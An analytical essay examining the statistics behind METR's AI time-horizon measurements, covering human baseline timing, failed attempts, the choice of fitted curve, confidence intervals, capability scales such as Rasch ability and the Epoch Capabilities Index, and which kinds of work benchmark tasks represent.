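The effect of a failure depends on when it happens. If the fourth baseliner had given up after 20 minutes, the survival analysis would have given an estimate of almost exactly 3 hours, because nearly everyone is still working at that point, so the failure adds hardly any information. A survival analysis therefore discounts most of the quick guesses that METR's pay scheme encouraged.

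In the first study, METR kept 286 successful attempts out of about 460 at the HCAST tasks and dropped the failures for two reasons. Measuring how each task's success rate rises with time would have taken far more attempts than it could collect, and many people seemed to fail for reasons that don't apply to an AI model, such as boredom, interruptions or a lack of the right expertise. The second reason is sound for someone who was called away, but weaker for someone who worked for six hours and got stuck, since the task may have been hard.

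Leaving out failed human attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are, as METR acknowledges. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of November 2026 found that counting these attempts raised the models' time horizons by 28–47%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's would rise from 59 minutes to between 76 and 87. The omission therefore understates what agents can do, although critics usually accuse METR of exaggerating it.

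An online essay, *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, uses the failures differently. It compares each model's success rate with the baseliners' at every task length to find the longest tasks on which the model is more reliable. By this measure, time horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. But the result relies entirely on the failure rate, which is the part of the baseline data that METR trusts least. Rated the same way as the models, METR's baseliners have a 50% time horizon of only about an hour and a half, although METR was willing to pay them for up to eight hours on a task. Kwa and colleagues thought this figure was artificially low because so many people had given up early. A measure that treats those people as the human standard will show AI overtaking humans too soon.

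### Newcomers and maintainers

Baseliners are new to the task, while a programmer who maintains a piece of software already knows where things are, what went wrong last time and which fixes the team would accept. METR tested how much this matters using a handful of real problems that maintainers of one of its own code repositories had already solved. It gave some of these problems to outside baseliners.

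| Problem | Maintainer | Baseliner | Ratio | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 16 | 76 minutes |
| Issue 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 5.5 | 93 minutes |
| Issue 9-2 | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 14 | 64 minutes |
| Issue 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 18.6 | 88 minutes |

The baseliner's solution to issue 8 was not good enough to use without changes, so a proper fix would have taken longer. Issue 11 required only simple comments in ten files. The usual summary of this experiment, which Kwa and colleagues also give, is that maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster.

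The last column shows that the newcomer needed between an hour and an hour and a half more than the maintainer in all four cases. Another interpretation, consistent with this gap, is that newcomers spend a fixed amount of time finding their way around and then work at a fairly normal speed.

How long a maintainer would need for "a four-hour task" depends heavily on which interpretation is right. If maintainers are always 5 to 18 times faster, it would take them 13 to 48 minutes. If newcomers lose a fixed hour or so, it would take maintainers two and a half to three hours. Four problems are too few and too small to show which is right, and applying the 18-fold ratio to tasks of many hours goes well beyond the evidence. METR also designs its ordinary tasks to need little background knowledge, so the gap there should be smaller than in its own repository. But when METR's staff watched recordings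 of 50 attempts, baseliners still spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things they needed to know, such as how to set up port forwarding.

Whose time to use depends on the purpose of the measurement. METR ran three AI models from 2024 on the repository problems, and their success rates were roughly what the baseliners' times would predict, but lower than the maintainers' times would predict. No model solved issue 11 in about 30 attempts, although a maintainer needed only five minutes. This makes sense because an agent, like a baseliner, is new to the code. A newcomer's time therefore seems to be a better measure of how hard a task is for an agent.

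An employer would want to know the maintainer's time, since the maintainer would otherwise do the work. *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks*, a blog post, argues on these grounds that METR is comparing AI with the wrong people. Most software development depends on knowledge of a particular codebase, so the post proposes that METR use tasks that need such knowledge and baseliners who have it. This would better test whether an agent could replace an employee. The present times would still be correct, as long as people read "a four-hour task" as four hours for a competent person who doesn't know the codebase.

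### Does a constant error matter?

Witkin concluded that the human times are so poor that the chart cannot be fixed. The usual reply is that an error common to all the tasks leaves the doubling time unchanged.

Kwa and colleagues showed why this matters for forecasts. Starting from o1's time horizon of 39 minutes and assuming that time horizons double every 218 days, they projected that AI models would reach a time horizon of one working month about 4.8 years after o1's release. Halving all the time horizons would delay this by 0.6 years, whereas halving the speed of growth would delay it by 4.8 years.

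The November 2026 reanalysis supports the reply for two kinds of error. It allowed for the small number of attempts at each task, the failures and the guessed times, and still found, as ErnestScribbler had, that the doubling time moves by less than 10%. The confidence intervals of the individual time horizons became 14% wider. Witkin was right that METR computes its intervals as if the human times were exact, and he expected the missing uncertainty to be enormous. For random errors it was modest, because errors on single tasks partly cancel out across a suite.

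An error shared by all the baseliners does not cancel out. ErnestScribbler found that time horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3 if the whole group were too slow or too fast by as much as individual baseliners differ from one another. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon of 59 minutes could then be 26 minutes or 2 hours 16 minutes. The reply still works, but this uncertainty is a problem for anyone who quotes the 59 minutes as a fact about the model.

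### Errors that grow with task length

The reply fails if long tasks have a larger error than short ones. Suppose METR's time for a task is c × t^γ, where t is the true time. An agent's measured time horizon is then related to its true time horizon H by

log₂(measured H) = log₂ c + γ × log₂ H

The constant c only shifts the line, but γ changes its slope. If γ is above 1, METR overestimates the length of long tasks more than that of short ones, so the measured doubling time is too short by a factor of γ.

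Witkin answered the reply with an argument of this kind. METR's baseliners often work outside their specialities. This barely slows them on a very short task, but a specialist might finish a long one several times faster. If METR timed specialists, the measured times for long tasks would fall closer to those for short ones, and the growth in time horizons would look slower.

How much slower the true trend is depends on where the error builds up. If METR's longest tasks really take a third of the recorded time and its shortest ones are correct, the suite's range of task lengths is about 3,300 to 1 rather than roughly 10,000 to 1. If the error is spread evenly over that range, a measured doubling time of seven months should really be about eight. This is why METR was not much worried about errors that vary with length in its January 2026 note.

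If the same threefold error built up between one-hour and ten-hour tasks, a tenfold rise in the measured time horizon would be only a 3.3-fold real rise, and a measured doubling time of four months would really be nearly eight. An error of this sort could account for most of the recent acceleration. METR's own data can't easily rule this out, because METR relies most on estimates for the long tasks.

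Kwa and colleagues at METR found a gap between estimated and measured times when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repairs to public software. Its builders had sorted the problems by how long they thought an engineer with a few hours' knowledge of the code would need. METR had baseliners try six of them. Two problems estimated at one to four hours took between two and three hours, as expected. Four estimated at under 15 minutes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The geometric mean of those four times is 33 minutes, but METR had assigned that category a time of about 4 minutes.

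Underestimating how long the easy problems take people made the weaker models look worse than they were. Claude 3 Opus had a time horizon of 50 seconds on SWE-bench Verified and more than six minutes on METR's own tasks, while o1 had 51 minutes on SWE-bench Verified and 39 minutes on METR's tasks. The doubling time was about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 days on METR's tasks for models from 2024. Other differences between the two sets of problems may account for some of this gap, but an eightfold error in timing the easy problems would explain a good part of it.

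Other errors in METR's times probably make progress look slower. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, baseliners spent 25% to 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This overhead makes short tasks look longer than they are but hardly affects long ones. Excluding failed attempts has a similar effect on measured progress, because people fail long tasks more often, so those tasks lose more of their slow attempts and look shorter than they are.

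Even random errors can distort the top of the scale. If many tasks truly take four hours, some will be recorded as taking 12 by chance, and an agent that can do four-hour tasks will appear to manage 12-hour ones. METR tried to remove this effect by adding more noise to the human times, measuring how the time horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This lowered Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes but hardly changed those of models older than Claude Opus 4.5. The correction is rough, since adding noise made no difference in some simulations and more than doubled the time horizon in others. Still, it suggests that the latest time horizons were overestimated more than earlier ones, which would again exaggerate the acceleration.

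Researchers can estimate task lengths without timing anyone. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) inferred each task's difficulty from which models failed it, then converted that difficulty into human time. They found a doubling time of about six months, close to METR's original figure. However, they set the conversion using METR's human times, so any error in those times that grows with task length would carry over into their estimates.

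The way METR assigns tasks could also bias the doubling time. METR tries to match people to suitable tasks. If it tended to give the hardest tasks to its strongest baseliners, the measured times for long tasks would be shorter than the rest of the group would need, and AI models would be improving faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without knowing which baseliner attempted which task, and has asked METR for the data.

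## Fitting a curve and reading off one number

Even if every human time in the suite were exact, an agent's time horizon would depend partly on the shape of the curve that METR fits to its passes and failures. The shape makes little difference to a 50% time horizon near the middle of the suite's range of task lengths. It matters much more for time horizons at higher success rates, and for the strongest agents, which pass nearly every task.

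### The logistic curve

METR uses the logistic curve, a standard S-shaped curve for outcomes that are either a pass or a fail. It works with the odds of success, p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of success. A 50% chance means odds of 1, an 80% chance odds of 4 and a 99% chance odds of 99. METR assumes that the logarithm of the odds falls by the same amount, β, each time the human time t doubles:

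ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

An agent with a higher α does better at every task length. One with a higher β loses reliability faster as tasks get longer.

At the 50% time horizon the odds are 1, and ln 1 is 0. Therefore α = β log₂(t), which gives

50% time horizon = 2^(α/β)

At the 80% time horizon the left-hand side is ln 4, so

80% time horizon = 2^((α − ln 4)/β)

An agent with a 50% time horizon of 4 hours (240 minutes) and a β of 0.6 has an α of 0.6 × log₂(240) = 4.74. Since ln 4 is 1.39, its 80% time horizon is 2^((4.74 − 1.39)/0.6), or about 48 minutes. Replacing ln 4 with ln 99 gives a 99% time horizon of about 1.2 minutes.

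The slope varies between agents. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80% imply a β of about 0.7. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% time horizon of about 70 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.4. Slopes from different papers are directly comparable only if the papers use the same logarithm. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) uses the natural logarithm of task length, so the 0.6 in the example would appear there as 0.87.

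To fit the curve, a computer searches for the α and β that make the agent's actual passes and failures most probable. METR groups similar tasks into families and divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so nine variants of one problem count as three tasks.

GPT-5's tendency to pass or fail the same task every time is common among AI models. If each attempt succeeded independently with the probability given by the curve, an agent's repeated attempts at a task would all have the same result about 60% of the time. The statisticians Drew Nguyen and Fithian found that the attempts all had the same result 83% of the time.

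### Higher success rates depend on the curve

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler model, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human time. Success then declines with task length in the way that a radioactive sample decays:

p = 2^(−t/T)

For an agent whose 50% time horizon, T, is 4 hours, the risk of failure is about 0.29% a minute. At that rate, its 80% time horizon is 77 minutes and its 99% time horizon is 3.5 minutes. Both are longer than the logistic curve gives, although the two curves agree at 50%.

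A third curve, the Weibull, adds an exponent k to Ord's formula:

p = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

If k is 1, this is Ord's model. If k is below 1, the risk per minute is lower on longer tasks. The table compares the three curves for the same four-hour agent, with k set to 0.6 as an illustration.

| | Logistic (β = 0.6) | Constant failure rate | Weibull (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% time horizon | 1.2 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 12 seconds |
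| 80% time horizon | 48 minutes | 77 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 50% time horizon | 4 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| Success on 8-hour tasks | 35% | 25% | 35% |

The logistic and Weibull curves agree on four-hour and eight-hour tasks, yet their 99% time horizons differ almost sixfold. An analyst with results only from tasks of several hours could not tell the two curves apart.

Ord's model makes most sense for a task with many steps in a row, where a mistake at any step ruins the attempt. Agents can often find and repair their mistakes, though, which weakens the analogy with decay. Tasks of the same length also differ in how risky they are. Averaging over risky and safe tasks produces a curve that drops quickly at first and then flattens, as the Weibull does when k is below 1. This would happen even if each task had a constant failure rate, so a poor fit to the whole suite would not refute Ord's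 account of what happens within a task.

METR compared the logistic, the Weibull and several other curves by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting the agents' results on it. The Weibull and most versions of the logistic did about equally well, so the data give little reason to prefer one set of high-reliability figures to another.

METR publishes 80% time horizons but called them something of an afterthought in its January 2026 note. The curve has only two parameters, so its top and bottom cannot be fitted separately. If an agent improves on very long tasks, the whole curve becomes shallower, which can shorten the agent's 80% time horizon. For recent models, reasonable alternative curves raised the 80% figure by up to 100%. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) argued that METR's 80% time horizons were off by about a factor of ten. One participant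 in the discussion of the article thought that any estimate of them currently depended heavily on the statistician's prior assumptions.

METR does not publish 99% time horizons. Estimating them would require far more tasks, including very short ones, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the estimate. METR expects them to follow a similar trend because the 50% and 80% trends are so alike. That is a reasonable guess about the rate of growth, but without a current 99% horizon to start from, we can't use it to project when agents will be 99% reliable at a day's work.

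### How failures on easy tasks lengthen the time horizon

METR fits its curve by maximum likelihood, which heavily penalises a curve for giving a very low probability to what actually happened. If a curve gives an agent a 99.9% chance of success on a task that takes a person five seconds, and the agent fails, the penalty is ln(1/0.001), or 6.9. A failure on a task with a 50% chance of success adds only ln 2, or 0.69. One careless mistake on a trivial task therefore counts as much as ten failures near the time horizon.

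AI models occasionally fail short tasks. Fitting these failures makes the curve shallower, which lowers the predicted chance of success on short tasks. But a shallower curve also declines more slowly as tasks get longer, and there are few long tasks to constrain it, so it may cross 50% at a much longer task length.

METR showed the size of this effect by altering Claude Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, but the 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% time horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. The mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 had shifted results in the same direction, because its software penalized steep curves.

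One way to make the fit less sensitive is to give all agents the same slope, so that a few odd failures cannot flatten a single agent's curve. Of the versions METR tried, this one best predicted the tasks left out of the fit, and it gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of a little over eight hours. Across the alternatives, recent models' 50% time horizons fell by up to 35%. METR still thinks its choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than its choice of curve.

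A single number can also hide an odd pattern of results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% time horizon of 59 minutes, but *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) pointed out that the model had passed about 60% of its attempts at tasks of one to two hours. It had failed every task of two to four hours, which pulled the fitted curve down. There were only six of these longer tasks, most of them from cybersecurity contests. Shash42 suspected that Anthropic had avoided training the model in cybersecurity because of the danger of misuse. If so, the 59-minute figure partly reflected a weakness in one subject.

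The same article argued that the logistic curve made a finding of exponential growth almost inevitable. In the discussion below it, a METR employee, speaking personally, replaced the curve with a crude straight-line fit and still found exponential growth. Another reader estimated each time horizon using only tasks of about that length, which widened the intervals but gave much the same trend. The choice of curve therefore affects individual estimates much more than the long-run trend.

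### Confidence intervals and saturation

METR calculates its confidence intervals with a bootstrap, a method of estimating how much a result would change with a different sample. Each repetition builds a new task suite by picking task families at random from the real one, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. It then resamples the tasks within each family and the attempts at each task, fits a new curve and records the time horizon. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the recorded values form the interval. Reproducing METR's analysis takes roughly 300,000 curve fits, mostly for the bootstrap.

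For most earlier models, the confidence interval ran from about half the estimate to about double it. In December 2025, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, more than four times the estimate.

To find where an agent's success falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the agent mostly passes and tasks that it mostly fails. The original suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more. Some of the imaginary suites would include few of the long tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 had failed, so the fitted curve would decline slowly and cross 50% at a much longer task length. Shorter tasks were much more plentiful, so the lower end of the interval was closer to the estimate.

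Shallow curves widen the interval further. Suppose the resampled results happen to show a 62% success rate on long tasks instead of 50%, which adds 0.5 to the log odds. With a β of 0.7, the time horizon moves by 0.5/0.7 = 0.7 doublings, or a factor of 1.6. With a β of 0.4, it moves by 1.25 doublings, or a factor of 2.4.

METR's enlarged suite of January 2026 had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR re-estimated Claude Opus 4.5 at 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes. This was a large improvement, but the next strong model, Claude Opus 4.6, was released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and Cotra gave an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for it. No task in the suite was longer than about 30 hours, so the upper part of that interval came from extending the curve into a region with no data.

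A handful of tasks could also move the estimate by hours. Leaving out the tasks whose descriptions or solutions were public reduced Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the drop came from a few machine-learning research problems, including one that Opus 4.6 solved every time and the older model had never solved. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thought the model was probably just good at such problems.

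Comparisons between models are more reliable than the separate intervals suggest. All the models attempt the same tasks, so an unusually easy set of long tasks would raise all their time horizons together. A METR researcher made this point in reply to *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a critique of the wide intervals, but conceded that METR's suite could no longer measure Claude Opus 4.6 accurately. The model's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours is weak evidence of how long a task it can do, even if it is clearly better than the model before it.

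Human time gives successive task suites a common unit, but each suite still runs out of tasks that the best agents fail. The harder tasks that Kinniment and colleagues used in November 2026 included some that the best agents failed, but METR will need harder ones again when agents complete most of those.

### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

To fit its curve, METR assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption in October 2026, using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models.

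Their simpler model replaces log₂(t) in the formula with a function f:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂(t))

The function f converts human time into difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian used a spline, a flexible curve made of pieces joined smoothly, and required only that longer tasks never be easier on average. They used the same f for all the AI models, which helps because no single model attempted enough tasks to determine the curve's shape. METR had tried a separate spline for each model and found no improvement.

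Their fuller model comes from item-response theory, which exam boards use to estimate candidates' ability and the difficulty of questions from the same set of answers. Each task has its own difficulty, which may be above or below the average for its length. Tasks in the same family tend to be harder or easier together, and repeated attempts by one agent at the same task tend to have the same result. The model calculates a time horizon by averaging over the difficulties that a task of a given length might have.

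Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted both models to four groups at a time and predicted the results on the fifth. They scored the predictions in 12 ways, which differed in how they penalised errors and weighted the tasks. Both models beat the logistic curve with a shared slope on all 12 scores, and that curve beat METR's usual one on 11. The improvement came mainly from AI models of the GPT-4 era with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For most individual AI models, the difference was too small to be statistically clear.

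They found that f was close to a straight line over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A 20-minute task was hardly more difficult for AI than a 3-minute one, so multiplying the time horizon by the same factor does not always mean the same gain in capability.

As a made-up example, suppose difficulty rises by 0.2 units for each doubling of human time between 2 and 30 minutes, and by 1 unit per doubling above 30 minutes. Going from 2 minutes to 30 is 3.9 doublings and requires about 0.8 units of extra ability. Going from 30 minutes to seven and a half hours is also 3.9 doublings but requires 3.9 units. METR's chart would show two jumps of the same height, although the second required five times as much extra ability.

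Small errors also shift the estimated time horizon a lot in the flat stretch, because tasks of very different lengths are about equally hard there. This could explain why the time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5 and from 8.5 to 3.6 when METR enlarged its suite.

Nguyen and Fithian assumed that the human times were accurate, so they did not investigate whether errors in those times caused the flat stretch. On short tasks, METR's baseliners lost time reading instructions and submitting answers. This could have made some very easy tasks look like ten-minute ones, which would flatten the curve about where the flat stretch appears. In that case, the flat stretch would reflect how METR timed the tasks more than what AI can do.

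The results hardly change the time horizons of the strongest models, for which all the curves nearly coincide. Nguyen and Fithian also don't dispute the exponential trend, since the fit doesn't use release dates. But they warn that nobody knows the shape of f beyond 30 hours. It could flatten again, which would make time horizons rise sharply without a comparable gain in ability, or steepen, which would make rapid progress look slow.

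### Does any measure have equal intervals?

The researcher Gregory Lewis argues that the problem is much more general, and that no existing measure of AI capability has equal intervals. A one-unit difference on such a scale represents the same amount everywhere. Temperature in degrees Celsius has this property, so we can compare how fast a room warmed in the morning and in the afternoon. Exam marks and benchmark percentages lack it, so although a higher mark suggests a better candidate, the size of the gap has no fixed meaning.

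The hours in a time horizon are equal lengths of time, but Lewis objects to treating them as amounts of capability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, and Claude Opus 4.6's was about seven hours longer. If hours were amounts of capability, this one new version would be a greater advance than all the progress in AI before it. On a logarithmic scale, the same step was about 1.3 doublings, less than a tenth of the about 14 doublings between GPT-2 and Claude Opus 4.5. We cannot tell from the test results which description is right.

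A small difference in raw score can accompany a large difference in time horizon. In the discussion of *How to game the METR plot*, one commenter noted that o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 66%, 70% and 75% on METR's original suite. Claude Opus 4.5 had twice the time horizon of GPT-5 and three times that of o3, but few people would call a programmer who scored 75% on a test three times as good as one who scored 66%.

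Lewis suggests that the time horizon may grow exponentially because the time a person needs tends to multiply as problems get harder. An adult might do from memory a multiplication that takes a child a minute, but need weeks of study to answer a graduate examination question. If each equal step in difficulty multiplies human time by the same factor, an AI model whose ability improves steadily will have an exponentially growing time horizon.

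This explanation does not make the time horizon redundant. A raw score depends on the mix of tasks in the suite, so METR could raise every recent model's score by adding a hundred one-minute tasks. Those tasks should hardly change the time horizons if the curve fits well. The time horizon is also the right measure for someone who only wants to know how long a task an agent can do.

This problem arises when people treat a length of time as a quantity of skill. Factories avoid it because they use standard times as amounts of time. Thirty jobs with a standard time of 15.2 minutes each add up to 7.6 hours of work, and managers don't infer that a worker on 30-minute jobs is twice as able as one on 15-minute jobs.

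Lewis's argument most weakens claims that progress is accelerating. If one part of a scale is stretched, steady progress will appear to speed up as models pass through it. He thinks this may have happened in 2024, when the best models moved from METR's very short tasks to its longer ones. Longer tasks may separate strong models from weak ones more sharply, because small differences in reliability at each step compound over many steps. Epoch AI found an acceleration at about the same time in other measures, but many of the benchmarks behind those measures were also new and separated models more sharply. The two findings may share a distortion, in which case they support each other less than they seem to.

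Lewis himself calls this evidence far from conclusive. It also explains the later speed-up in METR's figures less well, since by 2025 the best models had already mastered the very short tasks.

### Scales without human time

We can avoid the flat stretch by not converting ability into hours. If all agents share the same slope, the α in the formula can itself serve as the measure. Statisticians call it a Rasch ability, after a standard model for exam results. Increasing α by one unit multiplies an agent's odds of success by the same factor on every task, regardless of length.

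Nguyen and Fithian calculated Rasch abilities from their fuller model and rescaled them to fit METR's chart. The rescaled abilities matched METR's published time horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than the fuller model's own time horizons did. METR's straight-line assumption apparently produced a good measure of ability with somewhat inaccurate labels in minutes. Ignoring the flat stretch therefore matters little to people who use the chart only to follow progress, but it may mislead those who want to know how long a task GPT-4 could do.

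The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI publishes, goes further and combines dozens of benchmarks. It estimates a capability C for each model, along with a difficulty D and a slope a for each benchmark, and assumes that

score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model's expected score is 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Different models can take different benchmarks, so the index can cover more kinds of test than METR's suite and continue as old benchmarks saturate. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a newer version that has better-founded uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models.

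| Scale | What one step up means | What the scale gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage score | One more point on a fixed set of tasks | A meaning outside that set |
| Time horizon | One more hour of human time | Steps of equal difficulty |
| Rasch ability | The same multiple of the odds on every task | An everyday unit |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | The same change in capability, if the assumed curve is right | An everyday unit and a natural zero |

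The ECI has no natural zero or unit, so the ratio of two scores is meaningless. Epoch AI first scored GPT-5 at 2.7 and later at 150 because it had changed the scale. Differences between scores depend on the assumption that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, apart from its position and slope. Rasch abilities have a firmer basis for equal intervals, but those intervals are in the odds of passing the tests. Whether equal gains in those odds are equal gains in programming ability is an open question.

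People nevertheless use the ECI to measure speed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development) reported a finding by METR. Using the ECI, METR found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast (uncertainty range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. Gaining twice as many points a year means twice the progress only if a point near the top of the index represents as much improvement as one lower down.

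Because an index score has no unit, an employer also can't tell from it what work a model can do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two that score highest on its index.

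## Which kinds of work the tasks represent

Time study worked best on short jobs that a worker repeated all day by a fixed method. An analyst could time 30 pins on a drill press in a morning and then apply the resulting standard time to thousands more. Industrial engineers found it harder to time maintenance, office work and supervision, where few jobs repeat exactly and it may be unclear when one is finished.

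A fitter might replace one valve in 20 minutes but need four hours for another of the same kind because its bolts have rusted. Timing every repair would cost more than it saved, so in the 1950s Harold Maynard's consulting firm timed a limited number of benchmark jobs and sorted them into time ranges. A planner compared each new repair with the benchmarks and gave it the standard time for the range it seemed to fit, such as 1.2 hours for anything between 0.9 and 1.5. The standard time was often wrong for a single job, but engineers expected the errors to cancel out over a week's work.

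Offices could set standards for typing and filing, but not for deciding how to answer an angry customer. For supervisors, engineers mostly resorted to work sampling, which the British statistician L. H. C. Tippett introduced in cotton mills in the 1930s. At random moments, an observer notes what the person is doing. If a supervisor is talking to staff in 100 of 400 observations, that activity takes 25% of the day, give or take four percentage points. The company can't learn from this figure how long those conversations should have taken or whether they did any good.

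METR needs tasks with a clear start, a clear end and a way to check the result, and much office work has none of these. The work does not have to repeat naturally, because METR can reset a computer and set the same task again.

### How a task gets into the suite

In a company, a job like munge_data might involve several steps, of which only writing the conversion script would make a good test task. The job might start when a customer complains that a report looks wrong. An analyst then discovers that a supplier has changed its file format, asks the supplier what a new column means, decides what to do with the old records and writes the script.

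The suite's tasks have to be self-contained so that agents and baseliners start with the same information. This excludes work that depends on earlier conversations or long familiarity with a system, though METR acknowledges that most real work draws on such knowledge. The tasks also need clear instructions, which excludes finding out what the customer wants. In the example, the analyst had done most of the thinking before the task could be specified.

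Benchmarks leave out very long tasks because timing people on them costs too much. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an online essay, estimated that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and easily cost over a million dollars. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), METR usually pays baseliners $50 to $100 an hour plus $25 to $150 an hour in bonuses, so 3,200 hours would cost $240,000 to $800,000. But many attempts would fail, and METR would have to pay for those too.

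The need for automatic scoring probably excludes more kinds of work than any other constraint. A program can check whether a converted file matches the right answer, but it can't easily check whether a strategy is wise or an explanation would satisfy a customer. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 long tasks on a desktop computer, ran into this problem repeatedly. For example, if a task asked for the shortest walking route and the program checked only the points along the way, an agent could earn credit for a driving route. When the acceptable answers could not be listed, *OSWORLD 2.0* tightened the instructions or removed the task. Both changes make the benchmark fairer but remove some of the ambiguity of real work.

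The same team found that companies rarely publish complete professional workflows, because they contain private data or depend on in-house tools. Interviews with practitioners produced good tasks but were expensive. About 90% of the final tasks came from a small group of trained annotators, who learned unfamiliar fields partly from manuals and YouTube tutorials. So even a benchmark that aims for realism largely reflects what outsiders can learn about a job.

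Test builders also choose tasks by how hard they are for AI. According to its January 2026 note, METR mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within one or two years. METR tries to make these tasks equally fair to people and models, but the note acknowledges that this choice could bias the results. A task that no model seems likely to manage for a decade is unlikely to enter the suite, even if people do it every day at work.

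### Training on tasks that a computer can check

If these exclusions made every agent look three times as capable as it is, the doubling time would not change. But AI companies train their models on the same sort of task that passes the filters. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Any task with an automatic scoring program can be used for this training.

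Epoch AI noted that AI companies had deliberately targeted programming and mathematics. If other work improves more slowly, forecasts for it could be far off. Suppose, for illustration, that time horizons double every four months on checkable work and every eight months on other work. After two years, the first would have grown 64-fold and the second eightfold, so a discount used to estimate the second from the first, if right at the start, would be wrong by a factor of eight.

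METR can't easily avoid this by writing better tasks. According to the January note, a checkable task that didn't overestimate real-world performance at all would have to be more realistic than the tasks AI companies build for training, and those companies have a strong incentive to make their tasks realistic.

### Does human time predict success in other work?

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied METR's method to other fields, using nine benchmarks that included science questions, mathematics contests, self-driving and computer use. For many of these, METR had only a model's overall score and a rough idea of how long the tasks took people, so it looked for the time horizon that would best explain the score given the mix of task lengths. This is cruder than fitting a curve to results on individual tasks, so the estimate for any one benchmark is noisy.

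In software, mathematics and science, the best models of mid-2025 had time horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, and these were doubling every two to six months. Time horizons were far shorter in visual computer use, where an agent must read the screen and click in the right place, but they were growing at a similar rate. Tesla's self-driving software improved more slowly, with its time horizon doubling about every 20 months.

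Computer-use results have improved a lot since then. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on a cleaned-up version of the original OSWorld benchmark, whose tasks take people a median of about two minutes. But in the first results from *OSWORLD 2.0*, where the median task takes about 1.6 hours, the same model had the best score and completed only 20.6% of the tasks. Completion fell almost to zero on the longest tasks.

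If the log odds of success fall by the same amount each time human time doubles, these two results put Claude Opus 4.8's 50% time horizon for computer use at roughly 17 minutes. That is about 40 times shorter than the 12 hours METR estimated for the older Claude Opus 4.6 on software tasks. The comparison is crude, because the two benchmarks differ in much more than task length and the 12-hour estimate was itself very uncertain. Still, it suggests that computer use had not caught up with software by then.

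Length only partly explains why the new benchmark was hard. In one task, an agent has to claim expenses using a company's old reimbursement website. It must read instructions, find the right amount among messy receipts, trace the order through emails and bank records, and ask the user about an inconsistency. Agents usually clicked and coded well, but they forgot constraints, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped the final check. Some tasks that people found easy remained hard for them. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 54.8% of the available partial credit, so it often got a long way into a task without finishing it.

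Human completion time can fail to predict an agent's success even in software. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark contains more than 1,400 jobs from the freelance website Upwork, worth $1 million in total. Jobs that pay more should usually take longer, so agents should fail them more often. OpenAI found no correlation between a job's pay and a model's success, and METR's January note could not explain why. Pay may be a poor guide to hours, since clients also pay more for urgent fixes or jobs that nobody wants. But if pay does track hours reasonably well, the result is awkward for the time horizon, which ought to work best in software.

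The most extensive evidence from other occupations comes from Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They started with O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of the tasks in each occupation, and used GPT-4 to select the tasks where a language model might save at least 10% of a worker's time. This gave them 12,078 concrete examples of 6,648 tasks. Five models from a pool of 41 answered each example. People with experience of the job estimated how long each example would take and rated the answers from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant a manager would accept the answer without edits.

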